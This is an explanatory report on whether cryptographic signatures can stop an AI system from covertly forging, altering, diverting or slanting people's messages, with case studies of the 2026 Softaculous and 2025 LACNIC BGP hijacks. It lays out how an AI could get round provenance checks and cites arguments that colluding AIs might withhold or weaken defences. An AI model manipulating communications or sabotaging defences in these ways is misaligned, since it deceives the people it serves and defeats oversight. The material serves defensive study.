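# Can cryptographic provenance of communications limit covert manipulation by AI systems?

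## What a signature can prove about a message, and how an AI could interfere

Cryptographic provenance is evidence, secured by digital signatures, of who issued a message or file and whether it has changed since. Most people rely on it every day without seeing it. A browser checks a signature before it shows a bank's website, a phone checks one before it installs an update, and large mail services check them on incoming email. Engineers designed these checks to stop human fraudsters and spies. An AI system with access to a network could try the same tricks on far more people at once, forging, altering, diverting or secretly slanting what they say to each other. This would be covert manipulation, which means influencing people by means hidden from them. How much of it a signature can stop depends on what the signature proves.

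### How a signature works

Signing a message starts with computing its hash, a fixed-size number that a hash function produces from a message of any length. SHA-256, the most common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, which has up to 78 decimal digits. The same message always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same hash.

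The signer also needs a key pair, two numbers that software generates together. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the signer's software combines the private key with the message's hash to produce a signature, which travels with the message. The recipient's software can check the signature without the private key. It hashes the text it received, runs the signature through a calculation with the public key, and accepts the message only if the two results agree.

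RSA, a signature scheme from 1977, uses keys hundreds of digits long in practice, but the arithmetic also works on small numbers. In this example, a toy hash adds up each letter's place in the alphabet and keeps the last two digits of the total. Ana wants to send the message "Pay Lena today". The letters add up to 139, so the hash is 39. Ana's public key is the pair 187 and 3, and the private key is 107. Ana's software raises 39 to the power 107, divides by 187 and keeps the remainder, 96, as the signature. The recipient cubes 96 to get 884,736, divides by 187 and finds a remainder of 39. This matches the hash of the message, so the check passes.

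If someone changes one word on the way, so that the message arrives as "Pay Lars today", its letters add up to 157 and its hash is 57. The signature still gives 39, so the check fails. To pass it, the forger needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 57, and the obvious way to find one is to work out Ana's private key. That is easy with numbers this small. 187 is 11 times 17, and the private key, 107, is the number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 10 times 16. So anyone who can factor 187 can sign as Ana. A typical RSA key today has 2,048 bits, about 617 digits, and nobody is publicly known to have factored a number of that kind.

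The toy example has a second weakness. "Pay Neal today" has the same letters as "Pay Lena today", so it has the same hash, and Ana's signature is valid for it too. Someone could redirect the payment to Neal without touching the keys, because the signature is only as secure as the hash it relies on.

The recipient still doesn't know whose key 187 is. A certificate can show this, because it is a trusted issuer's signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website, device or organisation. Browsers come with a list of issuers they accept, called certificate authorities. When someone opens a bank's page, the browser checks the authority's signature on the bank's certificate, then makes the bank's server prove that it holds the matching private key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes checking that a website is authentic as the everyday use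 of a signature scheme. If the recipient can also check that each later message on the connection comes unaltered from the holder of a known key, the connection is an authenticated channel.

A valid signature shows that someone who could use a particular private key signed these exact bytes at some point. A certificate adds that an issuer believed the key belonged to a particular name. Neither shows whether the content is true, whether the named person was at the keyboard, whom the sender wrote the message for, or whether a later message correcting it went missing.

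### Six ways to interfere

A small literature considers how an AI could quietly rewrite an organisation's messages. In *Killer Apps*, Feldman, Dant and Foulds (2024) modelled such an attack on a Second World War manual in which American intelligence taught civilians to slow down an enemy with muddled paperwork and endless meetings. They had GPT-4 alter a business email from the public archive of the energy company Enron. It changed a place name, moved a date from May to June, and asked the recipient for two more documents. Such changes would pass for ordinary bureaucracy, as intended. They tested only the writing, not whether a recipient would notice the changes, and assumed an attacker already positioned between sender and recipient. They knew of no deliberate case, and they expected human operators behind any such tool because an AI acting alone might harm its own side.

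*Organizational Lobotomy*, a short story in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, uses the same idea. A program hidden in the servers of a forecasting company changes some emails and chat messages and invents others, until one of the founders trusts nobody and starts firing staff.

Rewriting mail on its way is one of six things an AI with network access could do to human communication.

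| What the AI does | Does a signature address it? |
|---|---|
| Forges a sender | Yes, if the recipient checks and has the right public key |
| Alters a message in transit | Yes, if the sender signed before the AI could reach the text |
| Diverts or suppresses a message | In part: an impostor at the wrong destination cannot sign as the real recipient, but no signature makes a message arrive |
| Resends a genuine message to other people | Only if the signed text includes the intended recipient and the date, and someone checks them |
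| Acts from a real account | No, the signature is genuine |
| Slants what people write or read at an endpoint | No, the change comes before signing or after checking |

Even in the two clear cases, an AI that cannot forge a signature can send its message without one. If the recipient's software shows unsigned messages in much the same way as signed ones, the forgery will be almost as convincing without a signature.

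Where the signing happens also matters. In the short story, the program runs on the company's own servers. DKIM is the signature that a sending domain puts on an email's body and chosen headers. A mail server normally adds it after the message has left the author's laptop. If a program on that server edited the message before it was signed, the signature would cover the edits and the recipient would see a valid email. A signature made on the author's own device would expose the same edits. Feldman et al. also imagined the AI keeping both versions of each message and showing the author the original. That too would work only if there were no check running from one person's device to the other's.

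If a bank's traffic is diverted to the wrong machine, that machine does not have the bank's private key, so the customer gets an error page instead of a convincing fake. The signature prevents the deception, but the customer still can't reach the bank. Suppression leaves even less to check. Senders can number their messages so that recipients notice a gap, but only once a later message gets through. Signed records can also be used for the route itself, as in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), where they specify which network may announce which internet addresses.

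An AI can mislead someone by resending an authentic message in a different context. Suppose a manager signs the words "Approved, go ahead" in reply to one colleague about one purchase, and an AI delivers them to another colleague about a different one. The signature still verifies because the message is unaltered. The remedy is for the signature to also cover the recipient's name, the date, and the message being answered.

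Signatures, by design, cannot address the last two rows. If the AI has someone's password or key, it can sign as that person. An endpoint is the device, account or software where a message is written before signing or read after checking. An assistant that drafts a person's replies or summarises their inbox works at an endpoint. An AI that is open about being one can also persuade people over a genuine channel.

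### The case that cryptography binds any intelligence

The best argument for cryptography is that, unlike most defences, it does not get weaker as the attacker gets cleverer. A clever attacker can persuade a guard, and may get a scam email past a filter that caught earlier ones.

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds a safety scheme on that argument. It assumes the worst case, an AI that aims to cause a catastrophe and knows the system's full design and source code. A simple program on separate hardware checks the AI's commands against a set of rules, and the machine the AI controls (a car, in the main example) obeys only commands that pass. Signatures protect the rules and the checking program against tampering. People sign on terminals that stay offline and switched off between uses, with the private keys in chips on USB sticks. Wang, Liang and colleagues write that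 the guarantees of cryptography hold "regardless of an adversary's intelligence level", provided the underlying assumptions remain valid and the secret keys do not leak. They estimate that guessing a 256-bit key would take about 6 × 10^47 years if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor.

However persuasive, patient or capable an AI is, it needs either a fast method, if one exists, or an enormous amount of computing to factor a 617-digit number.

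The conditions carry a lot of weight, though, and there are more of them than the two in that sentence:

- The mathematical problem under the scheme must really be hard.
- The private keys must stay secret. That rules out theft, and also badly generated keys that an attacker can guess and employees whom an attacker can trick into signing.
- The hardware must be sound. Wang and colleagues put hardware-based attacks outside their scope.
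- The software must carry out the scheme correctly. Anthropic had already found, before turning to the mathematics, that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find exploitable programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries.
- Somebody has to run the check and act on the result.

Wang and colleagues also overreach when they conclude from the guarantees that even an AI with infinite intelligence could break a cryptographic system only by trying every key. This does not follow, and it is false for signatures, because a forger has the public key, which determines the private one, and can attack the mathematical link between them. In elliptic-curve schemes, which sign much of today's internet traffic, the private key is the number of times the software adds a fixed point on a curve to itself, and the public key is the resulting point. Recovering the number from that point is called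 the discrete logarithm problem. The best general attack in the textbooks needs about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit key, which is infeasible in practice but far fewer than the 2^256 needed to try every key.

Greater intelligence could still help an attacker, because signatures rest on hardness assumptions, which are claims that no fast method exists for solving certain mathematical problems. Nobody has proved such a claim for any signature scheme in use, and a proof would settle P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science. People believe these assumptions because good mathematicians have looked for fast methods for decades and found none, which is evidence about how well humans search. If a fast method exists, a better searcher may find it and break a guarantee that was supposed to hold against any intelligence.

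In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a broader argument for defensive technology in reply to *AI 2027*. That scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI systems with goals of their own that win the trust of their company and the US government, then destroy humanity. Buterin granted most of the story for the sake of argument but doubted the ending, because defences against engineered diseases, hacking and persuasion would be improving at the same time. He argued that these defences should protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") more than pursue attackers, and that individuals should have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. Signatures fit this approach because they protect whoever checks them without relying on a central authority to watch for attackers.

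Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that armour is better where it is feasible but argued that it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody can wear body armour all day. The larger objection was that nobody in the scenario ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, so no AI could be trusted to build the defences, and even a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Kokotajlo accepted that slower progress would leave more room for defence. In the comments, Tom Davidson thought six months was a small gap, since new physical infrastructure takes years to roll out anyway. Abram Demski, by contrast, argued that if all the best AIs collude, they can decline to produce the defence that matters, or produce a poor version.

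There is a decent answer to Demski in cryptography. Humans designed the signature schemes now in use, published them and put them into billions of devices before any capable AI existed, so nobody has to ask a suspect AI for them. This works only as long as the old schemes last. In the same discussion, Thane Ruthenis warned that a superintelligence's tools could not be trusted even with mathematical proofs, because the superintelligence would exploit bugs in the proof-checking software or people's misunderstandings of what the proofs covered. That worry applies again if the old schemes need replacing in a hurry.

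### The hardness assumptions after 2026

In 2026 the old schemes began to need replacing. AI models produced many mathematical proofs that year, but most of them don't affect signatures. Even a spectacular result in complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem needs, may not help a forger. A proof that some other problem is hard gives no method for factoring, and neither does a slightly faster way of solving a problem that computers could already solve. A fast algorithm for factoring, for discrete logarithms or for the newer problems meant to replace them would matter. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, noted in October that OpenAI's list of 376 papers contained no cryptography, and passed on reports that AI companies had discreetly begun testing their internal models on cryptography.

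By then an AI had already found a weakness in one signature scheme, HAWK. The scheme was a candidate in the process by which NIST, the American standards institute, chooses post-quantum signatures, which are designed to resist attack by a future quantum computer. In July, by Birch's account, Claude Mythos Preview worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and found a hidden symmetry that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, a test size called HAWK-256, the work of recovering a private key dropped from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the recovery took three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. No product used it, so nobody's messages were at risk, but the attack undermined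 a hardness assumption that had held up through two years of expert review.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures under them, which some old systems still accept. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure. Cryptographers had advised against 1,024-bit keys for years, but they are still used in email, since the DKIM rules as revised in 2018 still allowed them.

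On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. One describes a new attack, which would need a quantum computer that does not exist yet. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would also need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice schemes.

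More serious news came two days later, when the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods. British officials, whom the NSA had briefed, backed the claim. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the technical chief of Britain's cybersecurity centre as saying, "That discovery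 is new, and that discovery is valid."

So at least one deployed scheme is weaker than people thought, and nobody will officially name it. NIST's (2026) statement of 3 December names no algorithms and seems to deal only with the lattice research, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The NSA did tell operators of classified systems to find and remove several methods, some of which are common on websites and in software signing. But Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the agency does not call those methods broken, and that none of them is approved for such systems anyway.

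Most unofficial guesses, collected in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), are that the weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the programming language Go, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the curves P-256 and Curve25519 are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256 was broken, but noted that cryptographers call a scheme broken once an attack takes less work than advertised, even if it still takes too much computation to run in practice. John D. Cook passed on speculation that the strength of a 256-bit key has dropped from 128 bits to about 85, which would mean an attack takes several trillion times less computation, though still a very large amount. Marin Ivezic's sources said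 the lab expected to need six months or more to demonstrate the attack. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a similar New York Times report of a flaw in one version of elliptic-curve cryptography that can be exploited without a quantum computer.

These accounts may all trace back to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. What companies do at their own expense is better evidence. The security newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Many websites will need new certificates as a result, and Google seems unlikely to impose this over a rumour.

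If the problem is in the curves, it affects some provenance systems more than others. STIR/SHAKEN, which telephone carriers use to sign a statement about a caller's right to use the number shown, uses P-256, one of those curves. RPKI and most DKIM signatures use RSA, which the NSA accepts as a stopgap with larger, 3,072-bit keys.

Signatures have one advantage over encryption if attackers learn to break the underlying mathematics. A spy can store encrypted mail now and read it in ten years, but a forged signature only fools someone who still trusts the key. A bank, carrier or messaging service can therefore prevent such forgeries by replacing its keys before the attack becomes practical. This doesn't protect signatures that people check long after the event, such as those on contracts or archived photographs, or keys built into devices that nobody can update. An executive order in June gave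 US agencies until 2031 to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies joined, calls on everyone else to move quickly too.

Soghoian fears that a rushed migration, like a Y2K upgrade without the years of planning and testing, will take down important systems. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new, and HAWK shows what can happen to a new one. ML-DSA, the signature standard that most of these migrations adopt, has had far more scrutiny than HAWK and has not been broken. But it relies on structured lattices, and Anthropic said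 its November papers "lower our long-term confidence" in those, as quoted by Matishak and Martin.

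## The Softaculous hijack of August 2026: a false route that passed validation

In August 2026 an attacker diverted internet traffic meant for the software company Softaculous to an impostor server, which gave some of the company's customers a malicious update. The attacker did not have to break any cryptography. Softaculous makes Virtualizor, which hosting companies use to run many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer. If one of those computers checked for updates while its traffic was being diverted, it connected to the impostor, accepted a genuine web certificate for Softaculous's domains and installed what it received.

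Normally a diversion like this produces only an error message, because the impostor lacks the real site's private key. This attacker also lacked Softaculous's key, but got a certificate authority to certify a different key as Softaculous's. The authority checked who controlled the domains by connecting to them over the internet, and the false route sent those connections to the impostor too.

By early September nobody had publicly identified the attacker, and nothing in the technical accounts suggests that an AI took part. But an AI that gained control of a router in one badly supervised network could attempt the same thing without the mathematical discoveries that alarmed the NSA in December.

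### Why the smaller block wins

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, called autonomous systems (AS), each with its own number. Hetzner, the German company that hosted Softaculous's servers, is AS24940. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses they can reach. A network announces its addresses to its neighbours, and each neighbour that passes the announcement on adds its own number at the front. A distant router therefore receives a list of these numbers, called the path. The last number identifies the origin, the network where the addresses supposedly are.

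Announcements cover blocks of addresses. An address in IPv4, the older but still common format, is a 32-bit number written as four numbers from 0 to 255. The "/16" in 162.55.0.0/16 means that the first 16 bits are fixed, so the block contains every address beginning with 162.55. The other 16 bits can vary, which gives 2^16, or 65,536, addresses. A /24 fixes the first three numbers and leaves 8 bits free, which gives 256 addresses. One /16 can therefore hold 256 blocks of size /24.

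When two routes cover the same address, a router takes the one for the smaller block. If it has one route for 162.55.0.0/16 and another for 162.55.80.0/24, it sends traffic for 162.55.80.8 along the second, however long the path is. It compares other things, such as the number of networks on each path, only if the blocks are the same size.

The rule lets a company route one data centre's traffic differently from the rest. It also lets a stranger announce a small piece of someone else's address block and receive the traffic for it from every network that accepts the announcement. BGP alone cannot check who holds the addresses.

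### What the signed record covers

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) adds a partial check. The holder of an address block can publish a signed record, called a Route Origin Authorization, that names the block and the network that may originate it. The five regional registries that hand out internet addresses vouch for the holders' keys. The record can also include a maximum length. On a /16, a maximum length of 24 lets the named network announce the whole block or any piece of it down to a /24. If the holder sets no maximum length, the record authorizes only the exact block.

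A router that validates origins puts each announcement through three tests:

1. Does a signed record cover the announced block? If none does, the result is "unknown" and the router accepts the route as if RPKI did not exist.
2. Is the origin on the path the network named in the record?
3. Is the announced block no more specific than the maximum length allows?

The route is valid if at least one record passes both the second and third tests. If records cover the block but none passes both, the route is invalid, and a network that enforces the check discards it. In late July 2026, signed records covered about 67% of the blocks in the global routing table, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026).

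The record that grants permission is signed, but the BGP announcement is not, so anyone who can send announcements can write another network's number at the end of the path. The router checks that number against the signed record but does not check whether that network originated the route.

This catches many mistakes. If a network accidentally announces someone else's addresses under its own number, the second test fails. *A Brief History of the Internet's Biggest BGP Incidents*, from LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, distinguishes this error from one in which a network wrongly inserts itself into the path to addresses that belong elsewhere. The two errors need different remedies. In August the attacker left the true origin in place and inserted a false link next to it.

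### Thirty-three hours of false routes

At 20:57 UTC on Friday 28 August, a route for 162.55.80.0/24 appeared in the global routing table. Until then Hetzner had announced those addresses only as part of its /16. The new route's path ended in the network numbers 6204, 62390 and 24940, the last of which is Hetzner's. Read from the right, the path indicated that Hetzner had passed the route to AS62390, the Romanian hosting company NexonHost, which had passed it to AS6204, another Romanian network. Hetzner had sent no such announcement. Madory (2026), who analyses routing for the network-monitoring company Kentik, concludes in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* that the route probably started at NexonHost, through either a break-in or a customer who exploited gaps in its security.

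Hetzner's signed record named AS24940 as the origin and allowed prefix lengths up to 24. The false route satisfied both conditions, so every router that checked it classified it as valid.

Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026), which draws on an analysis by the routing researcher Mingwei Zhang, reports that 584 of the networks feeding public route monitors had the false route within a minute. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) gives the company's own measurements from 368 monitored networks, most of them large. All 368 carried the route at some point, and while it was active, about 72% of them would have sent traffic for the hijacked addresses to the attacker.

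The route also kept disappearing and coming back, and many networks temporarily ignore a route that does this. In the company's ten-minute snapshots, only one or two networks were still using it between 02:00 and 06:40 on Saturday morning. The company warns that its snapshots can miss networks at such times, but these figures suggest that the first "wave" of about 12 hours had long gaps. Averaged over all 33 hours, about 28% of the monitored networks were using the false route. This figure counts networks, not traffic, so it is only a rough guide to how many users the attacker could reach.

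Softaculous reported the hijack to Hetzner and had to escalate it repeatedly. At about 08:50 on Saturday, Hetzner began announcing 162.55.80.0/24 itself. The two competing routes were now for blocks of the same size, and most routers chose Hetzner's because its path was shorter. Within ten minutes, the measured diversion had fallen to zero.

Soon after 14:00 Hetzner withdrew its /24 announcement, and for more than five hours traffic followed the ordinary /16 to the right place. At 19:55 the false /24 returned with the same path. It lasted until 05:45 on Sunday, when Hetzner announced its own /24 again and this time left it up for days. Ipregistry takes the attacker's return as a sign that someone was watching the routing table, which is plausible. The fraudulent certificate rules out an accident in any case, but it does not settle whether NexonHost was a culprit or a victim. Neither Romanian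 company had made a public statement by early September.

### How the impostor got a genuine certificate

Besides diverting the traffic, the attacker needed a valid certificate for files.virtualizor.com, because Virtualizor's update program connects over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and requires the server to have one. The attacker applied to Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that issues certificates automatically.

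Before issuing a certificate, Let's Encrypt sets the applicant a challenge that only someone in control of the website should be able to answer, then connects to the site to look for the answer. It does not check the applicant's legal identity. In this case it looked up Softaculous's domain and got the correct address, but the false route carried its connection to the attacker's machine, which returned the expected answer. The resulting certificate covered 26 of Softaculous's domain names and appeared in the public certificate logs at 21:30:29, 33 minutes after the hijack began.

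The certificate's signature was valid. It accurately recorded Let's Encrypt's belief that the attacker's key belonged to Softaculous, but that belief was wrong. Let's Encrypt later revoked the certificate, too late to protect anyone who had already installed the update.

Certificate authorities had long known about this danger and had a defence against it. The authority connects to the website from several vantage points on different networks, and issues the certificate only if enough of them get the right answer. Let's Encrypt has done this since February 2020, and now uses one primary vantage point and four remote ones. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* describes how the system's designers tested it against real BGP hijacks, which they staged ethically, and found that it added negligible delay. In 2025 such checks became compulsory for all authorities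 that browsers trust.

The defence works well when the false route and the true one are equally specific. If the attacker had announced the whole /16, as Hetzner did, networks close to the attacker would probably have preferred the false route, and networks close to Hetzner the true one. Some vantage points would then have reached the real server, which could not have answered the challenge, and the application would have failed.

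In August no other /24 competed with the false one, so any network that accepted it used it, wherever that network was. Only vantage points on networks the false route had not reached could still connect to the real server. In the company's 21:30 snapshot, the closest to the time the certificate was logged, 214 of the 368 monitored networks were on the false route and the other 154 still had the /16. The certificate was issued, so enough of Let's Encrypt's vantage points must have been using the false route. Checking from several places can reveal a false route only if the networks disagree about it.

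Both halves of the attack had been used in cryptocurrency thefts in 2022. Attackers hijacked a route to obtain a valid certificate, then used the certificate to send malicious code to visitors of KLAYswap, a South Korean exchange. Madory quotes an analysis by Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton, who stress that the exchange had set up its encryption properly. It was vulnerable because the certificate system relied on routes being genuine.

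The other theft hit Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. On 17 August 2022 someone announced a route to a /24 block of Amazon's addresses that the service used, and forged an Amazon network as the origin. Amazon's signed records allowed routes for blocks as small as a /24, so the forged route passed validation. Routers preferred it because Amazon's own route was for a block 8,192 times as large. In less than two and a half hours the attacker stole about $235,000 through a fake version of the site. Amazon later changed its records to match its routes exactly, but four years after the theft Hetzner's record also allowed routes for smaller blocks than the one Hetzner announced.

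### Who received the update

Virtualizor says the malicious package reached "a handful of servers". It cannot list them because the requests went to the attacker's machine and do not appear in the company's logs, so it asked everyone who runs Virtualizor to check. The only victim with a published count is AlbaHost, a hosting provider that found changes on 5 of its 34 Virtualizor machines. The malicious package gave the attacker full control of each machine it infected, and one such machine can run virtual servers for many separate customers.

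The estimate of a handful of affected servers may be too low. The company argues that few were affected because a server had to check for updates while its own traffic was going to the attacker. But if 28% of networks were on the false route at an average moment, a server that checked once at a random time during the 33 hours had roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching the attacker. AlbaHost's share was 15%. The estimate could still be right, but the measurements don't establish it, because the number of victims also depends on how often servers checked, which networks they were on and how much of the time the attacker was offering the package.

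The false certificate also covered the website where Softaculous's customers log in and pay their bills. The company warned that anyone who had used the site that weekend might have been connected to the attacker, and told them to change their passwords. It did not report any altered pages or messages. Still, this part of the attack is the more worrying one for covert manipulation, because a customer on a diverted connection would have seen the right address and no browser warning. They would have had little reason to question an instruction on the page, such as a request for new payment details.

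The attack was hidden from users, but within 33 minutes the false route was in the data of public route monitors and the certificate was in a public log. Either could have triggered an alarm if someone had been watching for it. Madory points out that an automatic monitor might have accepted the new /24 because the origin looked right, but thinks Hetzner's engineers should have noticed that almost every monitored network was suddenly reaching part of Hetzner through a little-known Romanian hosting company.

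### The same check with a strict record

The published numbers are enough to repeat the routers' check and see what a stricter record would have done.

| Test on the announcement of 162.55.80.0/24 | Hetzner's record in August, maximum length 24 | Strict record, maximum length 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the block inside 162.55.0.0/16? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the stated origin AS24940? | Yes (forged) | Yes (forged) |
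| Is the length within the maximum? | Yes, 24 is not more than 24 | No, 24 is more than 16 |
| Result | Valid | Invalid |

The forged origin passes in both columns, and the difference between them comes entirely from the maximum length that Hetzner chose. By setting it to 24, Hetzner authorised 511 different announcements, from the /16 itself through its two /17 halves and four /18 quarters down to its 256 /24 blocks, but it normally made only one of them.

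Under the strict record, every network that discards invalid routes would have refused the false /24. Madory believes the route would then have spread too little for Let's Encrypt's vantage points to agree, so the attacker would not have got a certificate. He is probably right, since most large carriers now discard invalid routes, although many smaller networks don't check them. But nobody can test this, and the outcome would have depended on which networks stood between the attacker and those five vantage points.

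The attacker could also have forged an announcement of the full 162.55.0.0/16, which would have passed even the strict check because the block, origin and length all match. But that route would have been no more specific than Hetzner's own, so it would have had to compete with it, and the detour through NexonHost would have made the forged path longer for most of the world. Some networks would still have chosen it and sent their customers to the wrong server. However, the certificate check from several places would have had a good chance of denying the attacker a certificate, and without one the impostor server could have produced only errors.

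Strict records have a drawback, which may be why operators avoid them. The holder must sign a new record whenever it wants to announce a smaller block. Hetzner countered the hijack on Saturday morning by announcing a /24, which passed validation only because of the same permissive record that had made the attacker's route valid. With a strict record, Hetzner would have had to publish another one for that /24 first, or networks that discard invalid routes would have discarded its announcement along with the attacker's.

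The internet's engineering standards nonetheless advise operators to leave out the maximum length except in special circumstances, and Hetzner seems to have accepted this advice. By 3 September its record had a maximum length of 16. Ipregistry noticed the change but found no announcement of it from Hetzner.

A strict record does not stop an attacker who keeps the real origin and block size and forges only the link beside the origin. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) describes a campaign that switched to this method. In June the attackers claimed 13 blocks of Chinese carriers' addresses under false origins, which origin validation can catch. From 19 July they kept the real origins and inserted their own network as a supposed provider to the carriers, so the forged paths passed origin validation. At one point these paths covered 1,294 of China Mobile's blocks.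 A newer kind of signed record, in which a network lists its real providers, would expose the false link, but in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, Zhang (2026) counted only 4,136 networks that had published one by 16 November.

AS6204, which carried NexonHost's traffic to the rest of the internet, could also have blocked the false route without cryptography, by accepting only routes that NexonHost had some right to announce. A Hetzner block would have failed that test. On a mailing list for European network operators, Ben Cartwright-Cox noted that neither Romanian network included Hetzner in its published list of the networks whose routes it carries, and assumed that AS6204 had no filter at all. Another participant, Nick (2026), agreed that it looked that way. He said there are no generic tools for this kind of filtering, so many organisations update their filters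 by hand or let everything through, "at least until the first major incident".

### Whether a signed update would have held

Every check so far depended on routing. The origin check relied on an unsigned path, and the certificate authority relied on reaching the right server. A signature on the update itself would not have depended on routing.

*Signed Plugin Updates* (Dubey, 2026) describes how this works for plugins, which are add-ons for the website software WordPress. With each new version, the vendor signs a short file containing the package's hash, the product's name and the version number. The customer's website already has the vendor's public key and checks the package against the signed file before installing it.

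Softaculous had no such safeguard in August. Virtualizor admits in its statement that its update programs "did not yet cryptographically verify update packages". They accepted any package from a server with a valid certificate.

If the customers' machines had checked a signature, they would almost certainly have rejected the malicious package, reported an error and kept the old version. The attacker controlled the route, the server and a certificate for 26 domains, but nothing published suggests that they had any of the vendor's private keys. The certificate would not have helped them sign the package, because the update program would have checked the signature against a key it already had, without relying on any outside authority.

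This answer is inferred from how signatures work, and nobody has tested it on Virtualizor. It also depends on several design details. The public key has to be on the customer's machine before the attack. If the update program fetched the key from the same server as the package, the impostor would supply its own. Someone installing Virtualizor for the first time that weekend would have had the same problem, unless they got the key from somewhere else. The signed information also has to include the version number, so that an attacker can't pass off a genuine old release with known holes as the latest one. Even then, the attacker could still have withheld a security update by keeping customers from reaching the real server.

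The same reasoning applies to messages between people. If an author signs an email on their own device, a recipient who has had the author's key for months can check the signature regardless of which networks the email crossed. The customer on Softaculous's billing page had no such key to compare. Web browsers accept a new key for a familiar site whenever a trusted authority has certified it. This makes it easier for companies to replace their keys or move to a new host, but it also lets an attacker deceive customers by deceiving only the authority.

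Signed updates have existed for decades, and phones and major operating systems require them, but many smaller vendors have never adopted them. WordPress still does not check who made an update to a third-party plugin. Dubey, whose company sells such plugins, says that signing takes an afternoon to understand and a few releases to introduce, and that customers never notice it. Softaculous still listed signing as future work in early September. Version 3.2.9.9 of Virtualizor, released on 1 September, added only a scanner for signs of the attack.

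The protection that signing gives also depends on where the vendor keeps the key. On 2 November 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to send a malicious script through the update system for cPGuard, a security program for web servers. The program's maker, OPSSHIELD, says in its *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) that it detected the attack within 12 hours. By then the update had gone to nearly 3,000 customer servers, according to Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*. In a break-in like this, customers connect to the right server over the right route, so a correct certificate proves only that they have reached the vendor's compromised system. A signature can still protect them if the vendor signs updates on a separate machine that the stolen credentials do not open, but if the signing key is on the distribution server, the attacker can sign the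 malicious update too.

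## The Latin American hijack of July 2025: a false route obtained with forged papers

Nobody has established how the Softaculous attacker became able to send false routes to the rest of the internet. In a smaller hijack a year earlier, investigators found that the attacker had used forged papers to get a connection from a multinational network provider in another company's name.

The target was LACNIC, the Latin American and Caribbean address registry. The fullest account is *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) by APNIC, LACNIC's counterpart for the Asia-Pacific region. The two registries presented the case together at a conference in February 2026.

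### Email that never arrived

The first sign was a complaint from a user whose emails never reached the recipient, although a server had accepted them. It was late in the evening and the problem looked like a routine fault, so LACNIC's staff left it for the next day. When they looked more closely, they found that false routes were diverting part of LACNIC's own address space.

The diversion lasted about 20 minutes on the evening of 9 July, 15 minutes the next evening and 5 minutes on the morning of 12 July. The false routes reached only a small part of the internet. APNIC thinks the attacker was testing how far such routes would travel, though 20 minutes is also long enough to collect some mail. APNIC's explanation is plausible because the same network number had appeared in similar events affecting addresses from four of the five regional registries.

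Investigators identified an email server among the attacker's machines. APNIC does not connect it with the missing messages, but the obvious guess is that it accepted them. Mail servers usually deliver to each other without requiring a valid certificate, so an impostor server at the right address can accept a message, and the sender's server will log it as delivered. An attacker who diverts email therefore often doesn't need a fraudulent certificate like the one in the Softaculous case. If the server did accept the missing messages, the attacker could have read them or forwarded altered copies, though nobody has reported either.

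### Who checked what

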